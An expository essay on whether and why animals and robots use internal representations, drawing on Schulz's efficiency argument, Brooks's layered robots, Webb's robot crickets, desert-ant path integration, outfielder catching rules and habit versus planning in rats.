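Bill Skaggs challenged Schulz's account with the case of circadian clocks, which has little to do with redundant links. In plants, animals and even bacteria, the levels of certain molecules track the time of day. Skaggs argued that these clocks are among the most primitive representations, and that they evolved because light is unreliable. A cloud can darken the sky at noon but barely affects the clock. Schulz replied that an organism that uses light to form an internal state representing day or night would fit his account. He counts merely reacting to an internal clock as reflexive, because he treats detecting internal states as a kind of perception.

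The reply preserves Schulz's definition but largely fails to address Skaggs's point about the origin of representations. A circadian clock carries information that the current light does not, so it is a representation in the weak sense however Schulz classifies the response to it. An organism with a clock also behaves differently from one that reacts to light, for example when it is cloudy. The clock therefore helps the organism by giving it better information, rather than by producing the same behaviour with fewer resources.

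### Learning from fewer encounters

Icard compares the real frog with a frog that has a separate pathway for every pattern of light. The comparison takes into account the several stages between eye and tongue, which the count of links leaves out. If a thousand patterns should each trigger a flick of the tongue, and each pathway is a single link, adding a fly signal raises the number of links from 1,000 to 1,001. But if each pathway has five links, separate pathways need 5,000 links, while pathways that merge after the first link need only 1,004. Icard adds that the saving is larger when an animal uses the same representation for many purposes, as the mammal with four responses does. By Schulz's definition, though, the frog is probably still reflexive, because the signal arises in the retina, as part of perception.

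Icard thinks representational strategies probably evolved largely because they help with learning. An animal with separate reflexes has to learn 12 associations to connect three cues with four responses, but one with a shared state has to learn only seven. If the mammal notices an unfamiliar smell whenever it sees a predator, it can link that smell to the predator state and will then make all four responses to it. With separate reflexes, it would have to learn each response to the smell individually. However, an animal that wrongly links a harmless smell to the predator state will make four mistakes instead of one.

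In an exchange with Schulz, Shannon Spaulding accepted that reflexive and representational organisms could differ only in how efficiently they make some decisions, but suspected that other decisions are possible only for an organism that can represent its options. Schulz agreed that some decisions are hard to make by reflex. For example, an organism that represents A as the cause of both B and C might immediately act on A, not C, to bring about B. He thinks a sophisticated reflexive organism could mimic this if it quickly learned that acting on A works better. But until it has learned this, the two organisms may behave differently. Schulz therefore has to count the data needed for learning among the resources a reflexive organism uses, or accept that representation sometimes provides a new ability. He does allow that representation may have benefits besides efficiency.

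### Whether fewer links cost less

Drayson (2018), in a review of Schulz's book, questions whether Schulz's comparison of reflexive and representational organisms measures the right thing. In one of Schulz's examples, a reflexive organism has 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider", and representations reduce these to eight. Drayson objects that the table of dispositions is a theorist's description of how the organism is wired, and that the organism does not store it or consider which disposition to use. Building and maintaining the wiring takes energy, but it is unclear how to compare this with the resources needed to store and manipulate representations, or why changing a reflex should require attention.

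This is a serious objection to counting rows in a table as mental effort, but a less serious one to counting physical links, because sixteen reflexes need wiring whether or not the animal considers them. A count of links has to include those leading into each representation as well as the rules leading out. For the mammal with one response, adding a representation reduces the rules that end in behaviour from three to one but raises the total number of links from three to four.

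Drayson also complains that Schulz never explains how to measure cognitive efficiency. It could be performance minus effort or performance divided by effort, and these can rank mechanisms differently. A mechanism with performance 10 and effort 2 scores 8 by subtraction and 5 by division, while one with performance 20 and effort 8 scores 12 and 2.5. If two mechanisms are functionally equivalent, though, the one that takes less effort scores higher on both measures. Neither measure settles how to weigh different kinds of advantage, such as saving five links against hiding a few milliseconds sooner.

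Schulz's step from cognitive to neural efficiency is weaker. His main example is synaptic pruning, in which young mammals lose neural connections as they develop. Drayson points out that losing connections increases efficiency only if the energy saved outweighs any loss of performance or speed, and that Schulz's evidence linking cognitive and neural efficiency is correlational. Neurons also use energy for signalling, so a predator state that stays active all day could use more energy than several reflexes that are inactive until a predator appears. Even a real saving helps only if the animal can use it. A larger body, for example, is an advantage only where there is enough food to sustain it.

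Finally, Drayson thinks Schulz overlooks mechanisms in which the design of the body replaces internal processing, as in a cricket whose ears steer it towards a mate. In *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz does discuss the argument that selection should favour decisions that rely on the environment, because these avoid using resources on representation. He answers that this ignores the benefits of representation, and that the environment can also reduce the resources representations need, for instance when a notebook stores intermediate steps. This answer does not cover Drayson's case, because the cricket's ears may make representations unnecessary, whereas a notebook supplements them.

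### Grouping situations under pressure

Experiments on policy compression test whether people simplify their decisions when resources are limited. A policy maps situations to actions. Icard's example is a shopper who takes the first acceptable box of crackers, whatever the brand, and so treats many situations as one. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) measures the complexity of a policy by how many bits of information a person's actions carry about the situation. An animal that always hides has a policy complexity of zero. If an animal is equally likely to see a predator, hear one or detect nothing, and hides only in the first two cases, its policy complexity is 0.92 bits.

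When information is costly, the best policy follows the rule

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × exp[βQ(s,a)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is the expected reward, and P(a) is how often the agent chooses a overall. As in Icard's earlier formula, a large β means that the resource matters little. The term P(a) makes the most common action more likely in every situation. Suppose the right choice between hiding and grazing earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 2. Without P(a), the animal is right 88% of the time in every situation. With P(a), limited information makes the animal hide too often, so it is right 95% of the time when there is a predator and 74% of the time when there is none. Its average success is still 88%, but policy complexity falls from 0.43 to 0.39 bits.

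Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was equally likely to be rewarded. In another task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. People preferred the shared key, although the second was rewarded just as much. In a third task, when the time limit fell from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward both decreased, and people more often pressed the common key for the one image that needed a different key. A model of learning without a penalty on complexity did not predict these preferences, but the preferences were small, at most about a third of a standard deviation.

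The evidence on memory load is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people had to remember different numbers of images. The bias towards common actions increased slightly with the number of images, though perhaps not with every increase. Icard reports that earlier work by Lai, Gershman and colleagues also found more compression under greater cognitive load.

These results support the idea that people ignore distinctions when time or memory is scarce, but the simpler policy changes what they do and can lower their reward. Policy complexity also depends only on behaviour, so it is the same for a mammal with separate reflexes as for one with a shared predator state, if both behave the same way. The framework also proposes a mechanism. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, describes it as compressing the situation into a codeword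 and then decoding an action from it. Testing for such a codeword requires looking inside the brain. Icard cites evidence that information about the situation is compressed considerably on its way from the cortex to the striatum, where researchers think action selection begins.

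## Robots, crickets and desert ants

A robot is easier to inspect than a brain because its builder knows every part. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that moved around offices without any central description of the office. Jordanous (2020) looks back on *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the paper in which Brooks defended these robots. Brooks wanted to get rid of explicit representations and the specially prepared rooms in which earlier robots had worked. He took evolution as his guide and built behaviour from reactive layers that ran independently.

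### Layers that link sensing to action

Earlier mobile robots mostly worked in a cycle. They read their sensors, built a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks divided the work by activity instead. Each of his layers ran all the way from sensors to motors, so he could get one working in a real office before adding the next. His first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

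1. The lowest layer avoided collisions. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, added the forces up and moved the robot accordingly. If something was directly ahead, it stopped the robot.
2. The middle layer made the robot wander by choosing a random heading every ten seconds or so, which it added to the push from obstacles.
3. The top layer picked out a distant open space and headed for it. It overrode the random headings, while the lowest layer went on dodging obstacles.

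A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from desks. It stopped once it had lined itself up with a can. The arm began to reach when its controller detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the part that steered, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The stationary wheels replaced an internal record that a can was within reach. Brooks concluded that the world can serve as its own model, since it is always up to date and contains every detail, and the robot only has to sense the right part of it at the right moment.

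His argument is partly that a model takes time to build and update, and the world may change meanwhile. Suppose something relevant changes in an office once every 20 seconds on average, at random moments. If a robot needs ten seconds to update its model and plan a move, the chance that nothing has changed by the time it moves is e^(−10/20), or 61%. For a robot that reacts within a tenth of a second, the chance is 99.5%. Faster computers weaken the argument, because cutting the ten seconds to one raises the first figure to 95%. The two robots also differ in what they can do. A robot with a map can go back to a charger it passed an hour ago, which Allen could do only by luck.

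Allen also had some memory. When the lowest layer pushed the robot off course, the top layer had to correct the heading, so one component kept a running estimate of how the robot had actually moved. The current sonar readings did not contain that information, so the estimate was a representation in the weak sense. Such cases did not change Brooks's mind, because he thought the most anyone could say was that one process passed a number to another. He was arguing against the kind of symbolic description that a central planner consults. His case against such descriptions was good, but it leaves open how much a robot or an animal can do without any internal record of the past.

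### How a cricket's ears find the song

Unlike Brooks, Barbara Webb tried to reproduce the behaviour of a particular animal. Her robots imitate a female cricket walking towards a singing male. She built the first from Lego, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, and a later one could respond to recordings of real song.

A male *Gryllus bimaculatus* cricket sings in chirps, typically of four pulses at 4.7 kHz. Each pulse lasts about 20 milliseconds, with a gap of about the same length before the next. The female has to recognise this song and locate its source. Webb and Reeve explain in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* that locating it looks difficult because the wavelength is 6 or 7 cm but her ears, on her front legs, are only 1 or 2 cm apart, so the sound outside is almost equally loud at both.

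Tubes inside a cricket's body link its two ears. Sound therefore reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, from inside. The eardrum responds to the difference between the two. On the robot, two microphones 18 mm apart replace the eardrums, and a circuit delays each signal by 53 microseconds before subtracting it from the other. This delay is a quarter of a cycle at 4.7 kHz and about the time sound takes to travel 18 mm.

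Suppose the song comes from the left. At the left microphone, the delayed copy from the right is half a cycle behind the direct sound, a quarter for the journey across and a quarter for the delay, so subtracting it doubles the signal. At the right microphone, the direct sound and the delayed copy from the left are both a quarter of a cycle late, so subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. If each wave has an amplitude of 1, the response is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. A song from straight ahead gives about 1.4 on both sides.

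The arrangement also favours the right pitch. At double the pitch, the copy on the left would be a whole cycle late and would cancel too, so the two sides would not differ. When Webb's group played two songs at different pitches, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, although it had no separate filter for pitch.

### Four neurons that need no recogniser

Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a version of the robot that steers with four simulated neurons. Each ear drives an auditory neuron, which excites a motor neuron that turns the robot to that side. A louder sound makes the auditory neuron fire sooner. The auditory neuron that fires first also weakens the connection between the other auditory neuron and its motor neuron, so the robot turns to the side that fired first.

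The connection to the motor neuron weakens during a rapid series of spikes and needs a gap to recover, so only the start of each pulse has much effect. The motor neuron fires only after several pulses have started close together. A continuous tone keeps the connection weak, and in a slow song the effect of one pulse fades before the next arrives. The circuit that locates the song therefore also does not respond to most other sounds, even though it has no separate part for recognising the song.

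Webb and Harrison tested the robot on songs whose pulses began between 18 and 82 milliseconds apart. It tracked songs with intervals of 26 to 58 milliseconds, and tracked best at 34 to 50, much as crickets do. When two speakers played the same song, the robot went to one of them, or to the louder one if their volumes differed. When a song came from directly overhead, it turned about as though tracking something. When a continuous tone also played from one side, it turned away from the tone. Crickets do all this too, and biologists had taken such behaviour as evidence for separate circuits that recognise songs or choose between them.

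Even this robot has representations in the weak sense. The tired connection and the partly charged motor neuron carry information about the last fraction of a second, which the present sound does not. But nothing in the robot stands for the male's position. If it turns too far, the next few pulses of sound turn it back.

Webb and Harrison also found that they did not need a small predictive model. They gave a larger robot a visual reflex that used movement of the scene to correct unintended turns, but the reflex also cancelled the robot's intended turns towards the song. The robot could have predicted how the scene would shift during each intended turn and subtracted the prediction, but the shift depends on what is in view, and the timing has to be right. Webb and Harrison instead switched the reflex off during intended turns, as some insects seem to do. They then made the left motor run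 20% faster than the right. Without the reflex, the robot reached the sound in five of ten trials. With it, the robot did about as well as it had before the motor change.

### Where the simple cricket failed

The four-neuron circuit implies that a cricket hearing sound from both sides should turn towards whichever side starts slightly earlier, but Webb and Reeve report that real crickets did not. Finer measurements also conflicted with the circuit. A cricket on a treadmill begins to steer towards each pulse within about 50 milliseconds, before she could have registered the rhythm. She even steers towards a chirp with the wrong rhythm if it comes in the middle of a normal song.

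Webb and Reeve therefore redesigned the circuit. A fast pathway can steer towards any pulse, but a gate blocks it until a slower recogniser detects the right rhythm. After the song ends, the response to a test pulse takes several seconds to fade. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* describes a similar sequence. A female will steer towards an unattractive pattern from the side while an attractive song plays overhead, apparently because recognising the song has already enabled steering.

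The gate is a clearer case of a weak representation than the tired connection, because its state carries the information that a suitable song was playing a few seconds ago. The real cricket seems to have an internal state that the simplest successful robot lacked. The two mechanisms looked equivalent only because earlier tests had not distinguished between them, so a simple mechanism that reproduces an animal's behaviour may not be the one the animal uses.

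The recogniser still appears to be tiny. Zhang and Hedwig (2022), in *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity*, recorded from a network of five neurons. One copies the incoming pulses. Another responds to each pulse with a dip in voltage and then a delayed rebound. At the natural rhythm, the rebound coincides with the next pulse, and a third neuron responds most strongly to that coincidence. A fourth, the feature detector, sharpens the result, and the fifth supplies inhibition. The table gives the average number of spikes per chirp when Zhang and Hedwig changed only the first gap in a three-pulse chirp.

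| First gap | Incoming neuron | Coincidence detector | Feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 21.0 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 ms (natural) | 21.7 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| 80 ms | 21.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

The redesigned robot approaches in smooth curves, whereas crickets walking freely move in fairly straight stretches, with pauses and sharp turns. This may be because the robot has wheels and a wide turning circle, or because crickets behave differently off the treadmill. Webb and Reeve also had to invent the gate neuron, because researchers knew little about how the brain's recogniser connects to the legs.

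### The ant's running total

While the male sings, a female cricket can correct her course again and again. A desert ant on a Tunisian salt pan gets no such help from her nest, which is a hole in flat ground that may be more than 100 m away. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe how *Cataglyphis* ants cope. An ant gets her direction from light in the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind. She gets distance from her own strides and from the apparent movement of the ground. Path integration combines these into a continuously updated vector that points home. If step i has length sᵢ and direction θᵢ, the home vector is

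H = −(Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ, Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ).

If an ant ends up 30 m east and 40 m north of its nest, the nest is 30 m west and 40 m south of the ant, a straight run of 50 m. This calculation is the same however many turns the ant took on the way out.

Experimenters reveal the vector by moving the ant. In *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* (2026), they caught ants at a feeder 10 m from the nest and released them about 100 m away. The ants immediately ran the 10 m that would have taken them home from the feeder. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* (2017), experimenters caught some ants at the feeder, others halfway home and others just outside the nest, so that they had about 8, 4 or 0 m left to go, and released them all in the same unfamiliar place. Ants with a longer vector left ran farther in the homeward direction.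 A tailwind or a slope might explain the first result, but not this difference, because the surroundings were the same for each group. The difference must have come from something the ants brought with them.

The ant's running total of the distance and direction it has travelled behaves like a representation in the strong sense, because it can be wrong and its errors have predictable effects. Voegeli and colleagues describe ants that experimenters carried from a feeder straight to the nest entrance. Although nest odour, small landmarks and nestmates surrounded them, the ants hurried away from the nest, in the direction that would have led to it from the feeder. The total returns to zero only when the ant goes inside the nest.

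An ant also saves storage by keeping the vector from her last trip in long-term memory and reversing it to return to the food. In one set of experiments, researchers repeatedly moved ants from the food to a nearby release site before letting them go home. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned the direct way home from that site. They corrected the home vector only partly, and the outward vector shifted by the same angle, although nobody had moved the food. The ants seem to use one stored vector for both directions, which saves storage but causes this error.

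Suppose an ant forages in a square 200 m across and has to get back to within 10 cm of her nest. She could be in any of 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million positions, which can be recorded in 22 bits. By the test that gave the parity machine its two states, two outward journeys can share a state if they end in the same position, because the same run home suits both. Otherwise they need separate states. So any mechanism that takes her straight home from everywhere, without outside cues, needs about 4 million distinguishable states. An ant that stored every leg and retraced her steps would need more memory and walk much farther. The saving here comes from merging histories, whereas in Schulz's argument it comes from merging links between cues and responses. Scarce memory could limit what the ant stores beyond the vector, but it could not remove the vector without changing her behaviour.

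Biologists have begun to find the neural circuits involved. In 1995 two groups independently proposed a ring attractor, one for rats and the other for desert ants. Neurons in the ring excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest, so a single bump of activity forms and moves round the ring as the animal turns. Fruit flies have such a network in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, and bees have similar structures. Work on flies since 2022 has described how nearby circuits convert movement relative to the body into movement relative to the world. Voegeli and colleagues think that behavioural work now has to catch up, because showing that a circuit could support a computation does not prove that the animal performs it.

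### Vectors or a map

Unlike a home vector, a cognitive map would encode where feeding places lie relative to one another, because it is a unified representation of the whole foraging area. Biologists have long treated novel shortcuts, in which an animal takes a direct route between two familiar places for the first time, as the mark of such a map.

Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants would take shortcuts between feeders, using channels from which the ants could see only a strip of sky. Feeder A was 4.5 m from the nest and feeder B 5.7 m, in directions 45° apart, so the feeders were 4.1 m from each other. Each ant visited A four times, B four times and A twice more. The experimenters then removed both feeders and opened a new channel at A that led towards B's position in one direction. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side, which would happen by chance less than 1% of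 the time. Among 17 ants that knew only A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other. The strip of sky also distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The searches peaked closer to where the distorted compass would have put B than to where B had been.

Voegeli and colleagues have a simpler explanation for this apparent map use. With the nest at (0, 0) and A at (4.5, 0), B is at (4.03, 4.03). As the search at A fails, the stored vector for A loses influence and the one for B takes over. The ant then walks until her running total matches the vector for B, which takes her −0.47 m along the first axis and 4.03 m along the second. She never has to represent the route from A to B. Ten feeding places need ten stored vectors, whereas a table of direct routes between them would need another 45.

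*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) had already argued that a decentralised network could produce the map-like behaviour of honeybees without a coherent representation of the foraging area. *Ant Navigation* (Wehner, Boyer and colleagues) likewise concluded that ants learn one-way routes instead of maps. Where there are landmarks, ants also remember views and move in the direction where the current scene best matches a remembered one. Because scenery changes gradually, this can work from places the ant has never visited.

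Cheng (2012) describes map-like representation as debated for honeybees and doubted for ants. In 2014 Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues argued that bees must have a cognitive map, because they could still find their way after a shift in their internal clocks, which disrupts their use of the sun as a compass. Critics replied that the evidence was still unconvincing. Webb (2019), in *The internal maps of insects*, distinguishes a geometric map, like an accurate street plan, from a topological one, which records only which places connect. She thinks a simpler base model accounts for most insect navigation but does not fully explain some findings.

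A better test would be to take an ant from the nest, when her total is zero, and put her down at A among familiar landmarks. If she headed straight for B, she would be using a learned relation between the two places. Voegeli and colleagues report that preliminary attempts with *Cataglyphis fortis* failed. The evidence for ants therefore favours vectors and views. It is harder to establish that limited neural resources are the reason, because these experiments record where ants walk, not what resources a map would require. On ordinary trips, an ant with a map might behave exactly like one with only a vector. Their behaviour would differ if they were carried from a feeder to the nest entrance, where the map would let an ant go in. Almost nothing except an experimenter carries an ant home from a feeder, so selection has had little opportunity to favour this ability.

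### Representation-hungry problems

In 1994, partly in response to Brooks, Clark and Toribio accepted that many tasks need no representation, but thought he had drawn his examples from the wrong kind of task, in which the relevant feature keeps affecting the senses. In what they called representation-hungry problems, the relevant feature is either absent, like a distant place or a possible future, or abstract, like being valuable, which physically very different things can share.

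This explains a good deal of the contrast between cricket and ant. The cricket can hear the singing male, but the ant cannot sense her distant nest, and only the ant carries a lasting record of where her goal is. The cricket still has to retain some information about what is no longer present. A rhythm unfolds over time, so her recogniser needs a trace of the previous pulse, and the gate stays open after the song has stopped. The two animals differ in how much information they have to keep and for how long. The cricket has to keep roughly one fact, that a suitable song was playing, for a few seconds, while the ant has to keep a distance and a direction for the whole journey.

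The need for internal representation depends on the surroundings as well as the task. Wystrach and Graham (2012) argue in *What can we learn from studies of insect navigation* that simple panoramic views can explain seemingly complex behaviour without the need to identify objects. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* (2022) concerns a species that forages close to its nest, where landmarks are available as well as the path-integration vector. Odour is another cue, and *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a feeder 12 m from a nest, at right angles to the wind, to separate odour from the vector. Many other ants lay scent trails, which mark the route on the ground so that the ant only has to follow it, much as Herbert's arm relied on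 the stationary wheels.

Critics of Clark and Toribio build on such cases. They argue that a task involving something absent does not by itself require an internal stand-in, because the animal may be able to use a cue that is present, or its history may have changed it so that it now simply acts appropriately. They are right that homing in general can rely on a present cue, but no cue in the surroundings explains why the displaced ants ran different distances. The record might be in the body rather than the brain. Tired legs, for example, could indicate distance. But they could not indicate direction, and a bodily state that indicated both would still be a representation in the weak sense.

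The critics can still deny that the vector stands for anything, and say that the ant's outward walk only disposes her to run a certain way. That explanation fits a single run home, but it fits less well with an ant that reverses the vector to find food again, compares it with another to reach a second feeder, and searches in the wrong place when her compass is wrong. All three behaviours follow if the vector stands for a position relative to the nest.

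## Catching a ball and pressing a lever under time pressure

The desert ant's home vector saves memory by reducing an outward journey to one distance and direction. A baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball is short of time instead, because the ball may come down only three seconds after the batter hits it. The fielder could predict the landing point from the first part of the flight and run there. Or he could watch the ball and keep adjusting his run so that its image moves in a certain way, without working out where it will land. Psychologists have often treated this second method as a prime example of people using a simple rule instead of a complex calculation.

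### A rule for running

The physicist Seville Chapman proposed the rule in 1968, and *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains it using an imaginary screen. Suppose, similarly, that a fielder watches a ball coming straight towards him through an upright pane of glass one metre in front of his eyes. The height of the ball's image on the glass, in metres, equals the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from him.

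In this example, the ball lands 15 m from the batter after three seconds, gravity is 10 m/s², and there is no air resistance. After t seconds, the ball has travelled 5t metres horizontally and is 5t(3 − t) metres up. The table gives the height of the image, in metres, for fielders standing still at three distances from the batter.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 10 m | Fielder at 15 m | Fielder at 20 m |
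|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The fielder at 15 m, where the ball will land, sees the image rise at a steady speed. At 10 m the image speeds up because the ball will pass overhead, and at 20 m it slows down because the ball will fall short. Chapman's rule is therefore to run back if the image speeds up and forwards if it slows down. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation.

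The rule also works while the fielder is moving. If he has kept the image rising steadily, it is still high on the glass as the ball drops to eye level. The ball's height above eye level is then almost zero, so the ball must be very close to him, or the image would be low.

For balls that land to one side, researchers have proposed that the fielder might also keep the ball in a constant compass direction, or run so that its image traces a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* stresses that he can cancel the acceleration or keep the image on a straight line without predicting where the ball will be. He does need some trace of how fast the image was moving a moment ago to tell that it is speeding up. That trace is a representation in the weak sense, but it lasts only a fraction of a second, like the ones in Webb's robot cricket.

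### Runners in altered gravity

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the opposing view of Chodosh and colleagues, that a fielder such as Willie Mays looks at the ball, predicts where it will land, runs there at full speed and waits. Such a fielder should run in a straight line and have little need to keep watching the ball. In experiments, however, people run in curves and keep watching. In *The predictive outfielder*, a virtual-reality study by Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), they watched the ball for more than 90% of the time it was visible. In an earlier virtual-reality study, Fink and colleagues made some balls leave their normal path in mid-flight. The runners' responses fitted acceleration cancellation combined with a constant direction better than the straight-line rule.

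This evidence counts against a single early prediction, but a fielder could also keep updating his prediction as he runs. Aguado and López-Moliner propose a model that does this by combining the ball's image with two remembered quantities, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. At the start of the flight, the model estimates the time remaining as

T = 2sω/(gθ),

where s is the ball's diameter, θ is the angle it fills in the visual field, ω is the speed at which its angle of elevation increases, and g is gravity. With T and the image, the model can also estimate the landing point. Under normal gravity, this model and the optical rule produce almost the same paths, so Fink's data could not distinguish them.

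Aguado and López-Moliner therefore made gravity in the virtual world up to 10% stronger or weaker, and analysed data from 11 people who each attempted 900 catches. The predictive model matched gravity's effect on the runners' paths, but the optical rule did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19% and the simulated gravity 81%. If gravity is 10% stronger than Earth's, a runner who relies entirely on Earth's value would expect a ball that is in the air for 3.5 seconds to land 0.35 seconds later than it does. With the fitted weights, the error is only 0.06 seconds. People did tend to expect the ball too late in strong gravity. Like the ant's home vector, an internal value for gravity that causes predictable errors is a good candidate for a representation in the strong sense.

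The study is small, though, and its procedure may have encouraged prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it would arrive.

The optical rule also leaves some abilities unexplained. People do not rely on acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball, according to Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*. The best outfielders can also turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and turn round to wait for it.

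### The best policy with noise and delay

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, calculated how a fielder should run if his vision is imperfect and his reactions are delayed. Their simulated fielder gets noisy readings of the ball's position, which become worse as the ball moves away from the centre of his view. He combines these readings into a belief, made up of a best estimate of where everything is and how fast it is moving, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. He can run faster forwards than backwards. At each step, the program uses a model of the ball's flight to search for the sequence of movements with the lowest total cost:

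J = w₀ × (final distance from the ball)² + w₁ × (final uncertainty) + w₂ × (uncertainty along the way) + energy.

Here w₀, w₁ and w₂ are weights. After the fielder makes the first movement in the sequence and takes a new reading, the program plans again.

Belousov and colleagues first copied an experiment in which a ball flew 15 m in three seconds and a person started about 6 m from the landing point. The simulated fielder ran in a curve, as people do. The ball's image rose at a steady speed, and the ball's direction stayed constant to within five degrees. All the optical rules in the literature held about as precisely as they do for people, although nobody had programmed them in. When the ball flew over the fielder's head, too far for him to reach by running backwards, he turned away, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing point, which none of the rules described.

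In this second situation, Belousov and colleagues varied the ratio of the unpredictability of the ball's flight to the noise in the fielder's vision, and the ratio of the fielder's reaction time to the duration of the flight.

| | Flight fairly predictable | Flight unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Short reaction time** | Turns to the ball early and tracks it to the end | Alternates between looking at the ball and running ahead |
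| **Long reaction time** | Runs to the predicted point without looking | Misses the ball |

If the fielder starts where he can watch the ball throughout, a purely reactive policy replaces prediction when the flight is unpredictable and his reactions are fast. An outfielder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds loses only 7% of the flight of a ball that is in the air for three seconds. The catcher behind the batter may have only 0.4 seconds, and loses half. A pitch at 40 metres per second travels 8 metres before he can react, so he has to act on a prediction. This time pressure favours a model of the ball's flight.

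Even the reactive policies in this study rely on an internal estimate of the ball's position and speed, and the program always plans the simulated fielder's movements with a model of flight. "Reactive" describes only how he runs. The result shows that optical rules and model-based planning can produce the same behaviour in ordinary catches, but it does not show which of them people use. A fielder who followed the optical rule directly would run in much the same way with far less computation.

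*Computational elements of natural vision* points out that people with several separate rules would need some basis for switching between them. A single planner covers every case, which is one argument for it. But *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* describes another possibility from robotics, where training by reward can produce anticipatory movement without an explicit internal model or a ready-made optical rule.

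The best policy depends on what is penalised, as well as on noise and delay. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives exact solutions for chasing a target that moves at a constant velocity. If only effort is penalised, the best policy is mostly to head for the target's future position, but other combinations of penalties favour moving towards its current one.

### Planning and habit

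The baseball catcher needs a prediction because what he sees is already out of date. But prediction can also take time, especially if there are several possible actions to compare. Researchers have studied this delay in rats that press a lever to release a food pellet into a tray and then go to the tray to eat it.

To choose by planning, a rat would need a world model that predicts that pressing the lever puts food in the tray and that going to the tray lets it eat. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of steps, and three actions at each of five steps already give 243. Alternatively, the rat could store a single value for each action in each situation and choose the action with the highest value, which again uses memory to save time. A stored value is a representation in the weak sense, because it carries information about past rewards, but it does not indicate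 which food an action produces.

Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain how a learner can acquire these values without a world model. After each action, it compares the result with the value it had stored and corrects part of the error:

new Q = Q + α(r + Q′ − Q).

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the immediate reward, and Q′ is the highest stored value among the actions available next. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update corrects.

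Saving time in this way requires more learning data. Suppose all values start at zero, food is worth 1 and α is 0.5. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray rises to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever stays at zero, because going to the tray had no value yet when the rat pressed. The lever's value is 0.25 after the second trial and 0.5 after the third. A planner that remembered what happened on the first trial could give the lever its full value of 1 straight away. With a longer chain of actions, it takes more trials for the food to raise the value of the first action.

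The two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour as long as the food keeps its value. To tell them apart, experimenters let a trained rat eat its fill of the food, or make the rat ill after it eats some. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn from pressing that the food has lost its value. A planning rat should press less, because its world model connects the lever to food it no longer wants. A rat that relies on stored values should keep pressing, because it stored the value of pressing before the food lost its value.

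In the experiments that Drummond and Niv describe, rats given moderate training, such as four daily sessions, pressed less once the food lost its value, but rats given extensive training, such as fifteen sessions, kept pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, made heavily trained rats sensitive to the food's value again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, made moderately trained rats insensitive to it. These opposite effects are good evidence that the two behaviours depend on partly different circuits.

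### When thinking is worth the delay

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain can estimate an action's value by planning or from stored values, and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their simulations, planning was less uncertain early on because it makes better use of limited data. With training, the stored values improved, while planning kept some error that grew with each step it looked ahead. Stored values therefore came to control the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not the visit to the tray, which is one. This fits reports that heavily trained rats keep pressing for devalued food but visit the tray less, although the evidence about the tray is more limited.

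Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that in this account planning runs all the time, even when habit controls the action, so responses should not get faster with training. But rats at a maze junction at first pause and look from one path to the other, and they do this much less after long training.

Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal deliberates about an action only if

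VPI > R × τ.

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the average extra reward the animal would get from knowing the action's exact value. R is its average reward per second, and τ is how long deliberation takes. R × τ is therefore the reward it could expect to get in that time by acting instead.

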